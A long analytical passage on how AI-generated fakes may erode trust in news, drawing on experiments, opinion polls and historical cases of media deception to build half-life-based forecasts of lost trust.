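| X | 0.031 | 0.018 | ±0.05 |
| Instagram | 0.047 | 0.011 | ±0.07 |
| TikTok | 0.020 | 0.023 | ±0.05 |

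For every source except the SZ, the later figure is consistent with both a complete recovery and no recovery. The SZ's figure appears to show a recovery, but almost everyone in the follow-up sample trusted the newspaper, with an average of 2.997 out of 3, and a quiz is unlikely to make many people that loyal doubt it. Across the other five sources, the average fall in trust shrank from 0.034 to 0.014 points. Over a year, that would mean a half-life of about nine months, but the margins of error are too wide to rely on this estimate.

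A better follow-up would have to be far larger. It would need about 12,500 readers, half of whom had taken each quiz, to have an 80% chance of detecting the original loss of 0.05 sd, even if none of that loss had faded.

### When politicians cry fake

The quiz made people doubt pictures in general, whereas the liar's dividend depends on doubt about a particular true report. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested for it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), which covers five experiments with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a genuine report of one of four politicians, two from each party, making an offensive or embarrassing remark. They then saw a response the researchers had written for that politician.

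In four of the experiments, the politician either stayed silent or claimed that the story was false. When claiming it was false, the politician either stressed how hard it is to know what is true nowadays or accused opponents of a smear. When the story was a written report, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 sd compared with silence, and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21 sd. In the first experiment, 44% of participants opposed a politician who stayed silent, but only 32–34% opposed one who claimed the story was false. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable.

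Video was harder to dismiss. In four tests by Schiff and colleagues, claiming that a real video was a deepfake raised support only once, by 0.14 standard deviations. The claim in that test was an attack on opponents, and the test took place in November 2022, just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high.

The remaining experiment compared the appeal to uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation. The appeal gained 0.10 sd more support than the apology, but its advantage over the plain denial was only 0.06 sd and could be due to chance. Politicians have always been able to deny things, so synthetic media may have added little to the liar's dividend. But Schiff and colleagues point out that plain denials may work better now because people already suspect the news.

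Trust in the media, the outcome that matters most to a forecaster, was no lower after a false claim of misinformation than after silence in any of the four experiments. It was 0.12 sd lower after a false claim than after an apology, but a plain denial also left it 0.09 sd lower than an apology did. The apology probably raised trust, since a politician who apologises confirms that the journalists were right.

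People can lose a true belief even when their reported trust in the media doesn't fall. In the last experiment, when the politician stayed silent, 44% of people believed the remark was real, but only about 36% did when the politician falsely called it misinformation. Three earlier experiments found no clear change, but they asked a vaguer question.

A newer experiment suggests that video has become easier to dismiss. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 Germans, mostly students, a real video of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech. Participants were asked to imagine seeing it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk, and were then told that the politician had either apologised or called the video a deepfake. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the politician's leadership ability at about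 4.2 after the false deepfake claim and 3.0 after the apology.

This is a large difference, but most of it probably reflects the damage done by apologizing. Admitting to being drunk at work makes a politician look worse, whatever people think of the video. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that participants' belief that the video was fake accounts for only 0.2 of the 1.2 points. Schiff and colleagues had compared calling a video fake with staying silent, so the two studies don't show that video lost credibility between 2022 and 2024.

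Participants' doubts about a genuine video are more worrying than the main result. Grohmann and colleagues also asked whether someone had technically manipulated the video, with 4 meaning undecided and 7 meaning manipulated. For one of the two politicians, participants averaged 4.1 even after reading an apology in which the politician accepted the recording as real.

Trust in the media was again about the same in both groups, though with 182 people the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Participants who thought the video was fake trusted the media less, but they may have been distrustful before they saw it.

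### Warnings and the belief in real news

Politicians tell the public that anything could be fake. Journalists, teachers and governments do too, usually with good intentions. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) showed some of 897 Canadian adults short videos explaining how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. All the participants then judged whether online news items were true or false.

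The videos made people more likely to call news false, but no better at telling which news was false. Tulin and colleagues used signal detection theory, which measures how well people distinguish true items from false ones separately from their general tendency to favour one answer. An ordinary accuracy score can confuse the two, because if most items in a test are false, someone who becomes more suspicious of everything will get a higher score without getting any better at telling true from false.

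Outside the laboratory, extra suspicion mostly makes people reject true stories, because most news they see is true. Suppose that 95 of every 100 stories are true and that a warning makes people reject an extra 4% of true and false stories alike. For every 100 stories, they would wrongly reject about 3.8 more true ones and avoid 0.2 more false ones, a ratio of 19 to 1. The ratio depends on the share of false stories in a person's feed, and if half were false, it would be 1 to 1.

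Many British readers already seem to suspect that real news photographs are AI-generated. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025), 2,870 adults read the same article about protests in California, some with the original press photograph and others with a closely matched AI image. When asked whether AI had generated the picture, 47% of those who saw the real photograph without a credit said yes, as did 46% of those who saw the AI image without a label. Crediting the photographer and the agency reduced the share who were wrong about the real photograph only to 43%.

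These figures show that readers couldn't distinguish the two pictures, and that a printed credit did little to help. They don't show that nearly half of readers were convinced they had seen a fake, because readers had to answer yes or no even if they were unsure, and random guessing would have produced a yes half the time.

The choice of picture made almost no difference to whether readers asked for the outlet's newsletter, with between 36.5% and 39.3% doing so in every group. But readers who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, and rated the outlet lower, even when the photograph was real. Adena and colleagues conclude that the belief itself drives people away. That may be partly true, but they randomly assigned only the pictures. Readers who already disliked the outlet would be quicker to suspect it of using AI and less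 likely to want its newsletter anyway.

A case from Sudan suggests how people react to fakes outside experiments. In March 2024 a news presenter posted a recording in which General al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army, seemed to discuss an attack on civilians. Investigators later found that AI had generated it. According to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), most people who commented on the post distrusted it, but only 10.3% of the comments raised the possibility of AI. Commenters judged the recording mainly by who had posted it and whether it suited their politics. Some believed it was real and explained it away.

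Commenters aren't a representative sample of Sudanese people, and people who don't mention AI may still suspect it. But if most people judge recordings by their source, better fakes should change their minds less than a forecaster would expect from tests of how well people spot fakes. The same habit would also lead people to reject genuine recordings from sources they dislike.

### Surveys of trust in news

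In the experiments, single messages had small effects. If years of exposure to synthetic media had a much larger effect, public surveys should show trust departing from its earlier trend after late 2022, when ChatGPT and easily available image generators brought the technology to a mass audience.

American trust in the media was low well before then. Gallup's *Americans' Trust in Media Remains at Trend Low* reports that it first fell to 32% in 2016 and returned to that level in 2023. It fell to 31% in 2024 and 28% in 2025, then rose to 33% in 2026. A straight line drawn from the 1997 figure of 53% would give very different forecasts depending on which of several pre-2022 readings it passed through.

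| Last year used for the baseline | Trust in that year | Expected trust in 2026 | Actual trust in 2026, compared with expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 32% | 21% | 12 points higher |
| 2018 | 45% | 42% | 9 points lower |
| 2020 | 40% | 37% | 4 points lower |

The 2020 baseline is the most reasonable of the three, since it covers the longest period and ends at neither the 2016 low nor the 2018 peak. It puts American trust about 0.08 sd below its earlier path, but in 2025 it put trust 9 points below. The shortfall more than halved in a year because of Republicans, and it is hard to believe that fakes became less common or less convincing in that time.

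Gallup's headline figure could also miss further damage, because it doesn't distinguish between people with little trust in the media and people with none. In 2025, Gallup found that 36% of Americans had not very much trust and 34% had none. If synthetic media led everyone in the first group to lose their remaining trust, the headline figure would not change.

The three-point fall in trust in news that the Reuters Institute found internationally in 2026 is also hard to attribute to AI. Trust had been flat for the previous three years, while AI was already spreading. The fall is about 0.06 sd, which is close to the effect of the SZ quiz, probably by coincidence. The University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* notes that trust fell in 29 of the 48 markets, most sharply in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru. If AI was the main cause, trust should have fallen more where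 people see more fakes. To check this, a forecaster would need to measure exposure to fakes in each country, and national politics would still complicate the comparison.

Eddy reports, from Pew Research Center figures, that Americans' trust in information from both national and local news organisations rose between 2025 and 2026 across parties and age groups, while their trust in information from social media hardly changed. This would fit the model from the SZ experiment in one respect, since in that model fakes make established newspapers look better compared with the alternatives. But the model also predicts that trust in established outlets should fall, and it rose. Any other cause that raised trust in news organisations alone would explain the pattern equally well.

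AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that many American adults struggle to work out which information is true, and that fewer than half trust information from government agencies. Trust in the federal government's information on a range of major issues had declined since 2024. AI may have contributed to the confusion, but the change of administration in January 2025 is a more obvious reason for the decline in trust.

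### How much to attribute to AI

The surveys can't establish whether AI has lowered trust in news. With the 2020 baseline, American trust is 4 points lower than expected. If AI lowered it by 9 points (about 0.2 sd), something else must have raised it by 5, and the jump among Republicans could account for most of that. If AI lowered it by 0.5 sd, or more than 23 points, other causes must have raised it by about 19. Nothing in the record suggests an increase that large, so the surveys are evidence against a collapse in trust but are consistent with a moderate loss.

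Counts of fraud with cloned voices or faked video calls would measure a different kind of harm. Victims often can't tell whether AI was involved, so the number of reports depends on how many people suspect it as well as how many criminals use it. The money lost is also a poor guide to the trust lost. After Madoff's fraud, investors withdrew more than 20 times what his victims had lost, while another fraud of the same size might go almost unnoticed. To estimate lost trust from fraud figures, researchers would have to compare victims' friends and neighbours with similar people elsewhere, as Gurun and colleagues did.

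Persuasion by chatbots also needs to be measured separately from trust, because someone whom a chatbot has talked into a false belief may still trust strangers and newspapers as much as before. A forecaster who used how long such beliefs last to estimate how long distrust lasts could guess too high or too low.

That leaves the SZ experiment as the best source for a first gap. Participants were randomly assigned to quizzes, so the fall of about 0.05 sd in trust is an effect of the AI quiz and not of politics or the economy. But the experiment tested one four-minute lesson on people who had already lived with synthetic media for more than two years. Comparing the two groups can't measure any trust they had lost by then, because both groups had lost it equally. A typical person may also meet a convincing fake without ever finding out, in which case it won't lower their trust. Or they may read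 about fakes every week, and the small losses could add up faster than they fade.

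## Which past cases resemble AI deception

The German newspaper quiz provides a first estimate of how much trust AI deception can destroy, but little evidence of how long the loss lasts. Forecasters have to take a half-life from older cases, and the forecast depends largely on which case they choose. If the half-life is 40 years, which is consistent with the African surveys, 84% of a gap in trust would remain after ten years. If it is about four years, as polio cases in Pakistan imply, about a fifth would remain. If distrust faded as fast as readers' concern seems to have faded after the quiz, almost none would.

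### The argument for lasting damage

Someone who expects the damage to last for generations has to defend three claims:

1. Past betrayals left distrust that lasted for generations.
2. AI deception has the features that made that distrust last.
3. Nothing will remove the source of AI deception.

The claim that past betrayals cause lasting distrust is shaky, because the African evidence fails the strictest spatial tests and journals mostly publish studies of shocks that had a detectable effect. East Germans from heavily surveilled counties still seemed warier of strangers 16 years after the Wall fell. This shows that distrust sometimes lasts well over a decade, but not how often, which a forecaster needs to know.

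Whether AI deception resembles those cases depends on what recordings do for trust. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), the philosopher Regina Rini argues that recordings keep people honest. Sometimes a recording settles a dispute directly. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter. She released an audio recording from her phone, and he soon had to resign. More often, Rini thinks, recordings keep people honest without anyone playing them, because people describe events more carefully when a camera may have caught what happened.

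She expects convincing fakes to cause a series of public rows over whether a damaging recording is real. After each one, people will be less willing to treat any recording as proof. People who no longer fear being exposed will then lie more, and within a few years there may be little reason to trust what strangers say. If she is right, AI deception is more like the slave trade than it first appears, because it would lower generalised trust by making people less trustworthy, and justified distrust can last indefinitely.

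But Rini only suspects that cameras made people more truthful, and nobody has measured whether they did. She also limits the argument to public events, since most people don't expect anyone to record them at home. Trust between neighbours, which the slave trade and the Stasi seem to have damaged, depends much less on recordings. There is also little sign so far of the disputes she expected. In experiments up to 2022, politicians rarely gained by calling a real video a deepfake, although better fakes may have made such denials more plausible since then.

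Another philosopher, Don Fallis, makes a more modest claim in *Seeing is not believing*. He starts from the fact that people need some sources they can trust without much checking. Video has been one of them, and he argues that deepfakes reduce the information it carries. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 10% chance that a politician took a bribe. If the politician did, there is a 20% chance that a video of it will surface. If not, there is a 0.1% chance that a convincing fake will. A video should then raise the voter's estimate from 10% to 96%. If fakes become so easy to make that the chance of one surfacing rises to 5%, the same video should raise the estimate only to 31%.

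Habgood-Coote replies that viewers have always relied on the whole practice of making, editing and publishing recordings, in which people punish those who cheat, and not just on the video itself. In the example, if a newspaper publishes every genuine video but only one fake in 50, a video in that newspaper still raises the voter's estimate to 96%. Both philosophers can therefore be right, Fallis about a video from an unknown source and Habgood-Coote about one from a careful publisher. But if the voter doesn't believe that the newspaper checks its videos, his estimate is back at 31%, so trust in institutions becomes more important as video loses its value as evidence.

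In *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, Matthews (2023) compares a viewer of online videos to a driver in a county full of fake barns who happens to look at the only real one. Her belief that she sees a barn is true, but only by luck. On one theory of knowledge that Matthews examines, viewers are in the same position and can't gain knowledge from online videos. However, this doubt applies only where fakes are common. The driver can trust her eyes in the next county, and a viewer can switch to a publisher that checks its material.

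The claim that nothing will remove the source is the easiest of the three to accept, because nobody can withdraw the software. But a lasting ability to deceive doesn't necessarily produce lasting distrust. Photographers have been able to fake pictures for more than 150 years, and people still rely on photographs.

### The corpse factory and reports of the Holocaust

The closest historical parallel on the pessimists' side is the story, reported by *The Times* and the *Daily Mail* in the spring of 1917, that the Germans were boiling down their own dead soldiers for oil, soap and pig feed. *The German Corpse Factory* (Neander, 2013) traces the story to rumours in occupied Belgium and the Allied trenches, some of which arose from real German plants that processed dead animals. Propagandists and journalists combined these rumours with a deliberately mistranslated report by a German correspondent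 who had seen such a plant. Reuters, whose general manager held a senior post in British propaganda, spread the story worldwide.

Historians disagree about how far governments directed such campaigns. Adrian Gregory thinks that most atrocity stories began as public rumours, which the press then picked up. Neander describes a loop in which printing a rumour made it respectable and readers' reactions led to further articles. Newspapers also had a commercial motive. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online explains that exciting stories sold more copies, and that larger print runs let newspapers charge more for advertisements.

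In October 1925, John Charteris, a former head of British army intelligence, said in New York that he had invented the story, then denied saying so when he got home. On 2 December, the British government told Parliament that the story was false.

In September 1942, Jewish leaders in New York received a telegram from Switzerland reporting that the Germans were murdering the Jews of Warsaw and making soap and fertiliser from the bodies. The telegram was right about the murders but wrong about the soap. The American consul in Geneva said that the reports from Poland included horror stories left over from the previous war.

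Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, had the same reaction in August 1943. The Independent quotes him saying that reports of gas chambers reminded him of the corpse story, a lie that had led people to brush aside true accounts of German crimes. The reports he was dismissing were true, and according to the Jewish Virtual Library, Jan Karski of the Polish underground had told him about the mass murder of Jews nine months earlier. Even in September 1944, after the liberation of the Majdanek camp, the American magazine *The Christian Century* doubted the reports because they resembled the corpse story.

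So the fake was still affecting people's judgement 27 years after it appeared and almost 19 years after it was exposed. Neander has no doubt that it made the news from Poland less credible and delayed action that might have saved lives. He quotes the historian Walter Laqueur: "No one wanted to be misled for the second time within one generation."

Other historians and institutions put more weight on different causes. The David S. Wyman Institute, which studies America's response to the Holocaust, accuses Allied leaders of passivity, a charge that Neander thinks relies on hindsight. The Independent reports that the BBC and the Foreign Office tended not to believe Jewish sources. Roger Allen, a Foreign Office official, doubted the gas chambers because he couldn't see their advantage over a machine gun, a reason unrelated to the 1917 lie. An official who didn't want to act could also have used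 that lie as an excuse.

People who remembered the corpse story didn't all react the same way. Lord Halifax, the British ambassador in Washington, saw the telegram and wrote in his diary that the horror was much more likely to be true than in the last war. That November Rabbi Stephen Wise, a leader of American Jews, told the press that the soap story was true, and newspapers around the world repeated the claim.

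The officials' own words are good evidence that the memory influenced some of them, but not of how much it delayed a rescue, because nobody knows what they would have done without it. Pollsters never measured the distrust, so its half-life can't be estimated from this case. The case suggests, though, that distrust can lie dormant until someone makes a similar claim. A yearly poll about newspapers in the 1930s might have found no lasting damage, and a forecaster relying on it would have failed to predict the disbelief of 1942.

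### Children who grew up under the Nazis

Unlike the corpse story, which did harm after people stopped believing it, Nazi teaching about Jews did lasting harm because some people kept believing it. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) compared Germans born in different decades, using surveys from 1996 and 2006 with about 5,300 respondents in 264 towns and cities. The study counted people as committed antisemites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers on a seven-point scale to each of three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world.

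About 10% of people born in the 1930s met this definition, compared with about 4% of all respondents. After adjusting for education and other differences, the 1930s group's rate was 5.8 percentage points higher. They also scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on antisemitism averaged across seven questions. Part of this is because antisemitism is generally lower among people born later. Compared only with others born before 1950, the 1930s group's rate was 3.9 points higher and their average score about 0.17 standard deviations higher.

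The surveys took place an average of about 56 years after the war. If the smaller difference of 0.17 had faded with a half-life of 20 years, it would have been about 1.2 standard deviations in 1945, which is hard to believe because older Germans had heard the same propaganda. With a half-life of 40 years, it would have been about 0.45. So if schooling caused the difference and the difference faded steadily, its half-life was probably more than 20 years. But these children also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation, and a comparison of birth years can't separate the effects of those experiences from the effects of schooling.

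Voigtländer and Voth found no sign that the extra antisemitism among people who grew up under the Nazis was larger in towns with more radio subscribers, cinema seats or Nazi party members. They conclude that schools and youth organisations, which reached children everywhere, probably mattered more than radio and film. The effect was larger where prejudice had already been stronger. By their estimates, growing up under the Nazis raised the share of committed antisemites by about four percentage points where antisemitic parties had won no votes before 1914, and by about eight where those parties had averaged 10%. In towns where Nazi teaching had worked best, antisemitism was also higher among people born after the war, including those born after 1975.

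The study of Nazi indoctrination is the best evidence that deception can affect people for life, but it is a poor match for fake videos. The Nazi state controlled what children learned for up to 12 years and punished those who contradicted it, whereas a fake video competes with many other sources. The study also measures hostility to a minority rather than distrust. It would be a closer match for a government that used AI tutors to teach every child the same lies.

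### The argument for recovery

The case for a short half-life also depends on three claims:

1. Societies absorbed earlier kinds of media deception.
2. People and institutions learn to verify what they see.
3. When reliable sources become scarce, people value them more.

Habgood-Coote defends the first two. So does *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023), which points out that news organisations and fact-checkers have already adapted to photography and film. The third comes from the economists who ran the German newspaper quiz.

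Simon, Altay and Mercier also give reasons to expect little damage. They argue that false stories were already plentiful and cheap to produce, yet most people saw few of them because a small group of keen partisans consumed most of the supply. They don't expect more supply to create more demand. They cite an estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable news before misinformation gained the advantage. They acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies. It also predates today's video feeds, where fakes can reach people who never looked for them. Even if they are right that the initial gap will be small, it can still last a long time.

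### Faked photographs

Photographers were exhibiting retouched pictures by the 1850s. In the 1860s William Mumler sold portraits that seemed to show customers with their dead relatives, which he made by exposing the same plate more than once. After his trial in 1869 the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Habgood-Coote notes that the newspaper's fears for private reputations and future historians closely resemble recent warnings about deepfakes.

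Political fakes soon followed. After the defeat of the Paris Commune, a revolutionary government that ruled the city for two months in 1871, the photographer Eugène Appert faked photographs of its supporters committing atrocities. He photographed actors, replaced their heads with those of real Communards, and pasted the figures onto street views. In 1898 film-makers used toy boats to fake naval battles of the Spanish-American War.

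Newspapers altered photographs too. A writer in an 1884 photography journal said they altered every one to some degree before printing it. Professional pride changed this. By the late 1890s American reporters were presenting themselves as people who stuck to facts, and news photographers later followed them, turning "faker" into an insult. But the *New York Evening Graphic* was still printing staged and composite scenes of current scandals in the 1920s. The old alarm returned with digital editing, and in 1985 the *Whole Earth Review* announced on its cover the end of photography as evidence of anything.

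Habgood-Coote concludes that social norms can deal with faking. The history supports him, but it doesn't show that trust fell, let alone that it recovered quickly. Nobody surveyed trust in photographs, and the fears of 1869 may not have spread far beyond the newspapers. Many people probably trusted pictures too much. In the 1930s a historian still took Appert's montages for real photographs of staged events. News pictures did become more reliable, but that took roughly from the 1880s to the 1930s. If AI follows the same course, people will go on believing fakes for decades without trust collapsing.

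Rini argues that deepfakes could do more harm than faked photographs, partly because video feels more real than still images. AI can also produce so many fakes that people give up trying to judge what is true, and it can produce them quickly in response to a challenge. In 2016, a reporter accused Donald Trump's campaign manager of grabbing her arm. The campaign replied that no camera had caught it, and journalists then found two videos from different angles. A campaign could now dismiss such videos as fakes made overnight.

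Her fourth reason is the most serious. People could live with doubtful photographs because they could ask for a video, but they have nothing comparable to ask for when a video is doubtful. "It's not clear to me that there's a ledge after this one," she says in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019).

People coped with faked photographs for decades before they had any video to check them against, since the oldest surviving film dates from 1888. But they depended on photographs much less than people now depend on video. Until the 1880s, most newspaper pictures were engravings or other copies that artists made by hand. The period therefore shows that a society can manage without recordings it can trust, but not how a society that has relied on them for more than a century would adjust to losing them. Rini expects that adjustment to be difficult, even if the old habits of judging witnesses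 worked well enough at the time.

### Who learns to verify, and who pays for it

People aren't learning to spot fakes by looking at them. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a research review, describes evidence that people do no better than chance at telling deepfakes from real videos, and that they overestimate their ability to do so. Habgood-Coote's remark that most deepfakes look unconvincing is out of date, judging by the German newspaper quiz.

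Institutions have done better. American courts had to deal with double-exposed photographs as early as the 1860s, according to Starling Lab (2026), and their rules already allow each side to challenge a forgery. Judges could also be stricter about letting a witness vouch for a recording. Unlike a person scrolling through videos, however, courts have time and opposing parties who look for mistakes.

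Elections are a harder test, because voters must decide quickly. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the 2024 elections and found that generative AI did not have the large effects many people had predicted. This counts against the more alarming forecasts, but it mainly concerns who won. Voters could choose the candidates they would have chosen anyway and still become less sure of what they had seen. Generative AI has also improved a great deal since 2024.

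The norms of photojournalism also depended on photographers having careers to lose. A newspaper could dismiss a photographer who cheated, but it can't punish whoever runs an anonymous account. Habgood-Coote proposes demonetizing deepfakes, closing the forums that promote them and taking down open tools. These measures would discourage casual users more than governments or criminals, who can keep their own copies of the tools.

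The same quiz gives some support to the claim that reliable sources become more valuable when they are scarce, since the readers who saw the AI pictures stayed more loyal to their newspaper. But reliable sources benefit only if people can recognise them, and a printed photo credit did little to help British readers do so. Some people will also regard whichever source agrees with them as the reliable one, so scarcity would make partisan outlets more valuable too.

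### Fraud with a familiar voice

A phone scam that uses a cloned voice belongs in a different comparison class from a fake video of a president. The caller sounds like the victim's son and says he needs money at once. As with the slavers and the Stasi's informers, the danger seems to come from someone the victim knows. But once the mother reaches her son, she will learn that he didn't betray her, so she has reason to distrust phone calls but not him.

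A woman who gets an urgent call, supposedly from her son, can learn the truth more easily than someone watching political videos, because she can hang up and ring him. If checking takes €20 worth of time and trouble and a successful fraud would cost her €5,000, checking is worthwhile when more than one urgent call in 250 is fake. Families who check can keep trusting each other, and if a survey found them warier of calls, that wariness would be a sensible precaution.

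Distrust could still last if victims are too ashamed to tell anyone, or if older people stop answering the phone and lose touch with honest callers. Madoff's fraud is a better guide here than the corpse factory story, because news of a loss would spread among friends and family and could lead people who had lost nothing to avoid honest banks and businesses.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who deceived or betrayed | What misplaced trust cost | How long it went on | Did it end? | Could people learn the truth afterwards? |
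|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade | Raiders, and often neighbours or relatives | Freedom or life | Over 400 years | Yes, though local slavery sometimes continued | Partly, by watching how neighbours behaved |
| Stasi | Friends and colleagues who informed | A career or a university place | Almost 40 years | Yes, in 1989–90 | Yes, from files open since 1992 |
| Pogroms of 1348–50 | People who accused Jews of poisoning wells | For Jews who relied on their neighbours, their lives | About two years | Yes, though some towns went on celebrating | Rarely, because few Jews remained |
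| First World War atrocity stories | Newspapers, propagandists and people who spread rumours | A false belief, then disbelief in true reports | About four years | Yes | Yes for the corpse factory, in 1925 |
| Political and news fakes made with AI | Mostly strangers, often unknown | Usually a false belief, sometimes a bad vote | A few years so far | No | Sometimes, but many fakes are never traced |
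| Voice-cloning fraud | Strangers posing as family or colleagues | Savings | A few years so far | No | Usually, by calling the real person |

Wartime propaganda is the closest match for political fakes. In both, strangers deceive large numbers of people who rarely suffer any direct loss, and the greater danger is that people later reject something true. In the slave trade and under the Stasi, the betrayer was often someone close and the victim could lose a livelihood or a life, and these are probably the two differences that matter most. The pogroms fit worst, because they reveal an existing hatred more than a loss of trust.

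Every historical case in the table ended, but AI deception is continuing, so we can't use half-lives from those cases to predict how much new damage it will do over the next year. Faked photography also continued, which makes it a useful comparison despite the lack of measurements. It suggests that institutions can limit the damage from fakes even when they can't stop people from making them.

A forecaster should therefore start with past cases of media deception and use half-lives of months or years for trust in news, while leaving some probability that the effects last for decades, as the corpse factory's effect on people's judgement did. The forecaster should give more weight to the slave trade and the Stasi if Rini's mechanism appears, meaning that people lie to each other more because they can dismiss any recording. Repeated experiments on honesty could be used to watch for this, and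 should show it well before it lowers generalised trust.

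## Calculating a forecast and checking other people's

A forecaster who expects trust in news to recover within months or years, with some chance that it takes decades, still has to turn that view into a probability. One example is the probability that Gallup will measure American trust in the mass media at 20% or lower in September 2031. Calculating it requires a baseline, an estimate of the damage and a spread of half-lives.

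### The path without AI

Gallup took 25 readings between 1997 and 2022, the last of them shortly before the release of ChatGPT. A line drawn through only two of these depends heavily on which two. The one from 1997 to 2020, for example, puts trust in 2026 four points below its earlier path. A least-squares fit uses all 25 readings and picks the line that makes the squared misses as small as possible:

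expected trust = 54.6 − 0.76 × (year − 1997)

This better baseline gives about 32.5% for 2026, and the actual figure was 33%, so the four-point shortfall disappears. The 2023, 2024 and 2025 readings were three, three and five points below the line. These gaps could reflect an AI effect that something else offset in 2026, or just the usual scatter around the line, which is about three points.

The same line gives 29% for 2031 and 25% for 2036. It can't hold forever, since it reaches zero before 2070.

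Past forecasts made the same way show how far off this one might be. The line stops in 2022, nine years before the target, so the fair test is to fit a line to the readings up to an earlier year and compare its forecast for nine years later with the actual reading. Eleven such forecasts can now be checked. The line ending in 2007 gave 40% for 2016, when trust was 32%, and the line ending in 2009 gave 36% for 2018, when trust was 45%. The typical miss was about five points. Because the periods overlap, they amount to far fewer than eleven separate tests, and the true uncertainty may be larger.

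If forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points, the chance of a reading of 20% or lower in 2031 is about 5% without any damage from AI. A forecaster who instead extended the steep fall from 2018 to 2025 would expect 21% in 2031 and put the chance at nearly half. That difference is larger than the effect of any assumption about AI considered below.

### One shock, several half-lives

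In the first scenario, AI deception does all its damage at once. The picture quiz at the Süddeutsche Zeitung lowered trust by about 0.05 standard deviations, or a little over two points on this question. That is less than a single poll's margin of error, which Mediaite's *Trust in Media Sinks to All-Time Low* gives as four points.

Two earlier dips in the same series suggest how long such a loss might last. In 2004 Dan Rather of CBS News presented an inaccurate report about George W. Bush's military service. Gallup connects the controversy with a fall in trust from 54% to 44%. A year later trust had recovered to 50%. The gap had shrunk from ten points to four, which implies a half-life of about nine months. In 2016 trust dropped from 40% to 32%, and a year later it was 41%.

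Both recoveries were fast, but part of each dip was probably sampling error, which would have vanished by the next poll anyway. Also, a shock that faded slowly would have looked like part of the long decline, so nobody would have picked it as an example.

For illustration, then, put 50% on a half-life of one year, 35% on ten years and 15% on fifty. One year fits the two dips and the German readers' fading concern. Ten years is about as fast as the Stasi evidence comfortably allows, and fifty stands in for cases like the slave trade and Nazi schooling. The expected share of the gap left after *t* years is

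0.50 × (1/2)^*t* + 0.35 × (1/2)^(*t*/10) + 0.15 × (1/2)^(*t*/50)

which is 31% after ten years and 14% after thirty. The slow case has only 15% of the weight but supplies 43% of what is left after ten years and 69% after thirty. In percentage points, the remainder is 0.7 after ten years and 0.3 after thirty, and no ordinary poll could detect either.

The 31% is an average across three cases. After ten years, almost none of the gap remains in the fast case, half remains in the middle case and 87% remains in the slow case. A forecaster who averaged the half-lives first would get 11.5 years and wrongly conclude that 55% remains.

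Other weights give these results.

| Weight on 1, 10 and 50 years | Left after 10 years | Left after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 35%, 15% | 31% | 14% |
| 70%, 25%, 5% | 17% | 6% |
| 60%, 40%, 0% | 20% | 5% |
| 25%, 35%, 40% | 52% | 31% |
| 50%, 35%, 15%, with the slow case permanent | 33% | 19% |

Moving ten percentage points of probability from the fast case to the slow one adds nearly nine points to the share of the shock left after ten years, while making the slow case permanent adds only two. For a ten-year forecast, debating how likely very slow recovery is is therefore more useful than debating whether it takes fifty years or never happens.

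### Damage that keeps arriving

AI deception has not stopped, so a single shock is the wrong model for most of it. Under standing pressure, let *s* be the new damage each year and *r* the share of an existing gap that survives a year. Then

next year's gap = *r* × this year's gap + *s*

The gap levels off at *s*/(1 − *r*), where *r* is 0.5 for a half-life of one year, 0.933 for ten years, and 0.986 for fifty.

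Suppose that *s* is 0.02 sd. If one quiz costs 0.05 sd, that is the equivalent of two such lessons every five years.

| Half-life | Gap after 5 years | After 10 years | After 30 years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.04 sd | 0.04 sd | 0.04 sd | 0.04 sd |
| 10 years | 0.09 sd | 0.15 sd | 0.26 sd | 0.30 sd |
| 50 years | 0.10 sd | 0.19 sd | 0.49 sd | 1.45 sd |

The 1.45 is too large to take literally. After 50 years of steady pressure, which is one half-life, the gap would reach only half that limit, or about 0.73 sd. And with trust in the media at 33%, a loss of 0.7 sd would bring it to zero.

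The shorter-term figures are more believable, and they are much larger than what remains of a single shock. With the illustrative weights, ten years of pressure at 0.02 sd produce an expected gap of 0.10 sd, compared with 0.015 sd remaining from the one-off loss. A forecaster who knew exactly how fast people recover from one scandal would still miss most of the damage if new scandals kept coming.

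Under standing pressure, the half-life hardly affects the gap during the first few years. After five years, the gap is about the same with a half-life of ten years as with one of fifty, while doubling *s* doubles every figure in the table.

The polls put a rough ceiling on *s*. If AI had done 0.05 sd of new damage a year since 2023, with a half-life of ten years, it would have lowered trust by about 8.5 points by 2026. Trust that year was half a point above the fitted line, so something else would have had to raise it by nine points, slightly more than the largest of the eleven past misses. The jump among Republicans makes a large offset possible, but a forecaster shouldn't assume one.

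### How adaptation would lower the pressure

*s* depends on how often people learn that they were deceived, or hear that they might have been, and on how much trust they lose each time. Publishers who check their material make this happen less often. People should also lose less trust each time as they become familiar with AI fakes, because a reader who already knows that AI can fake a photograph learns little from another example.

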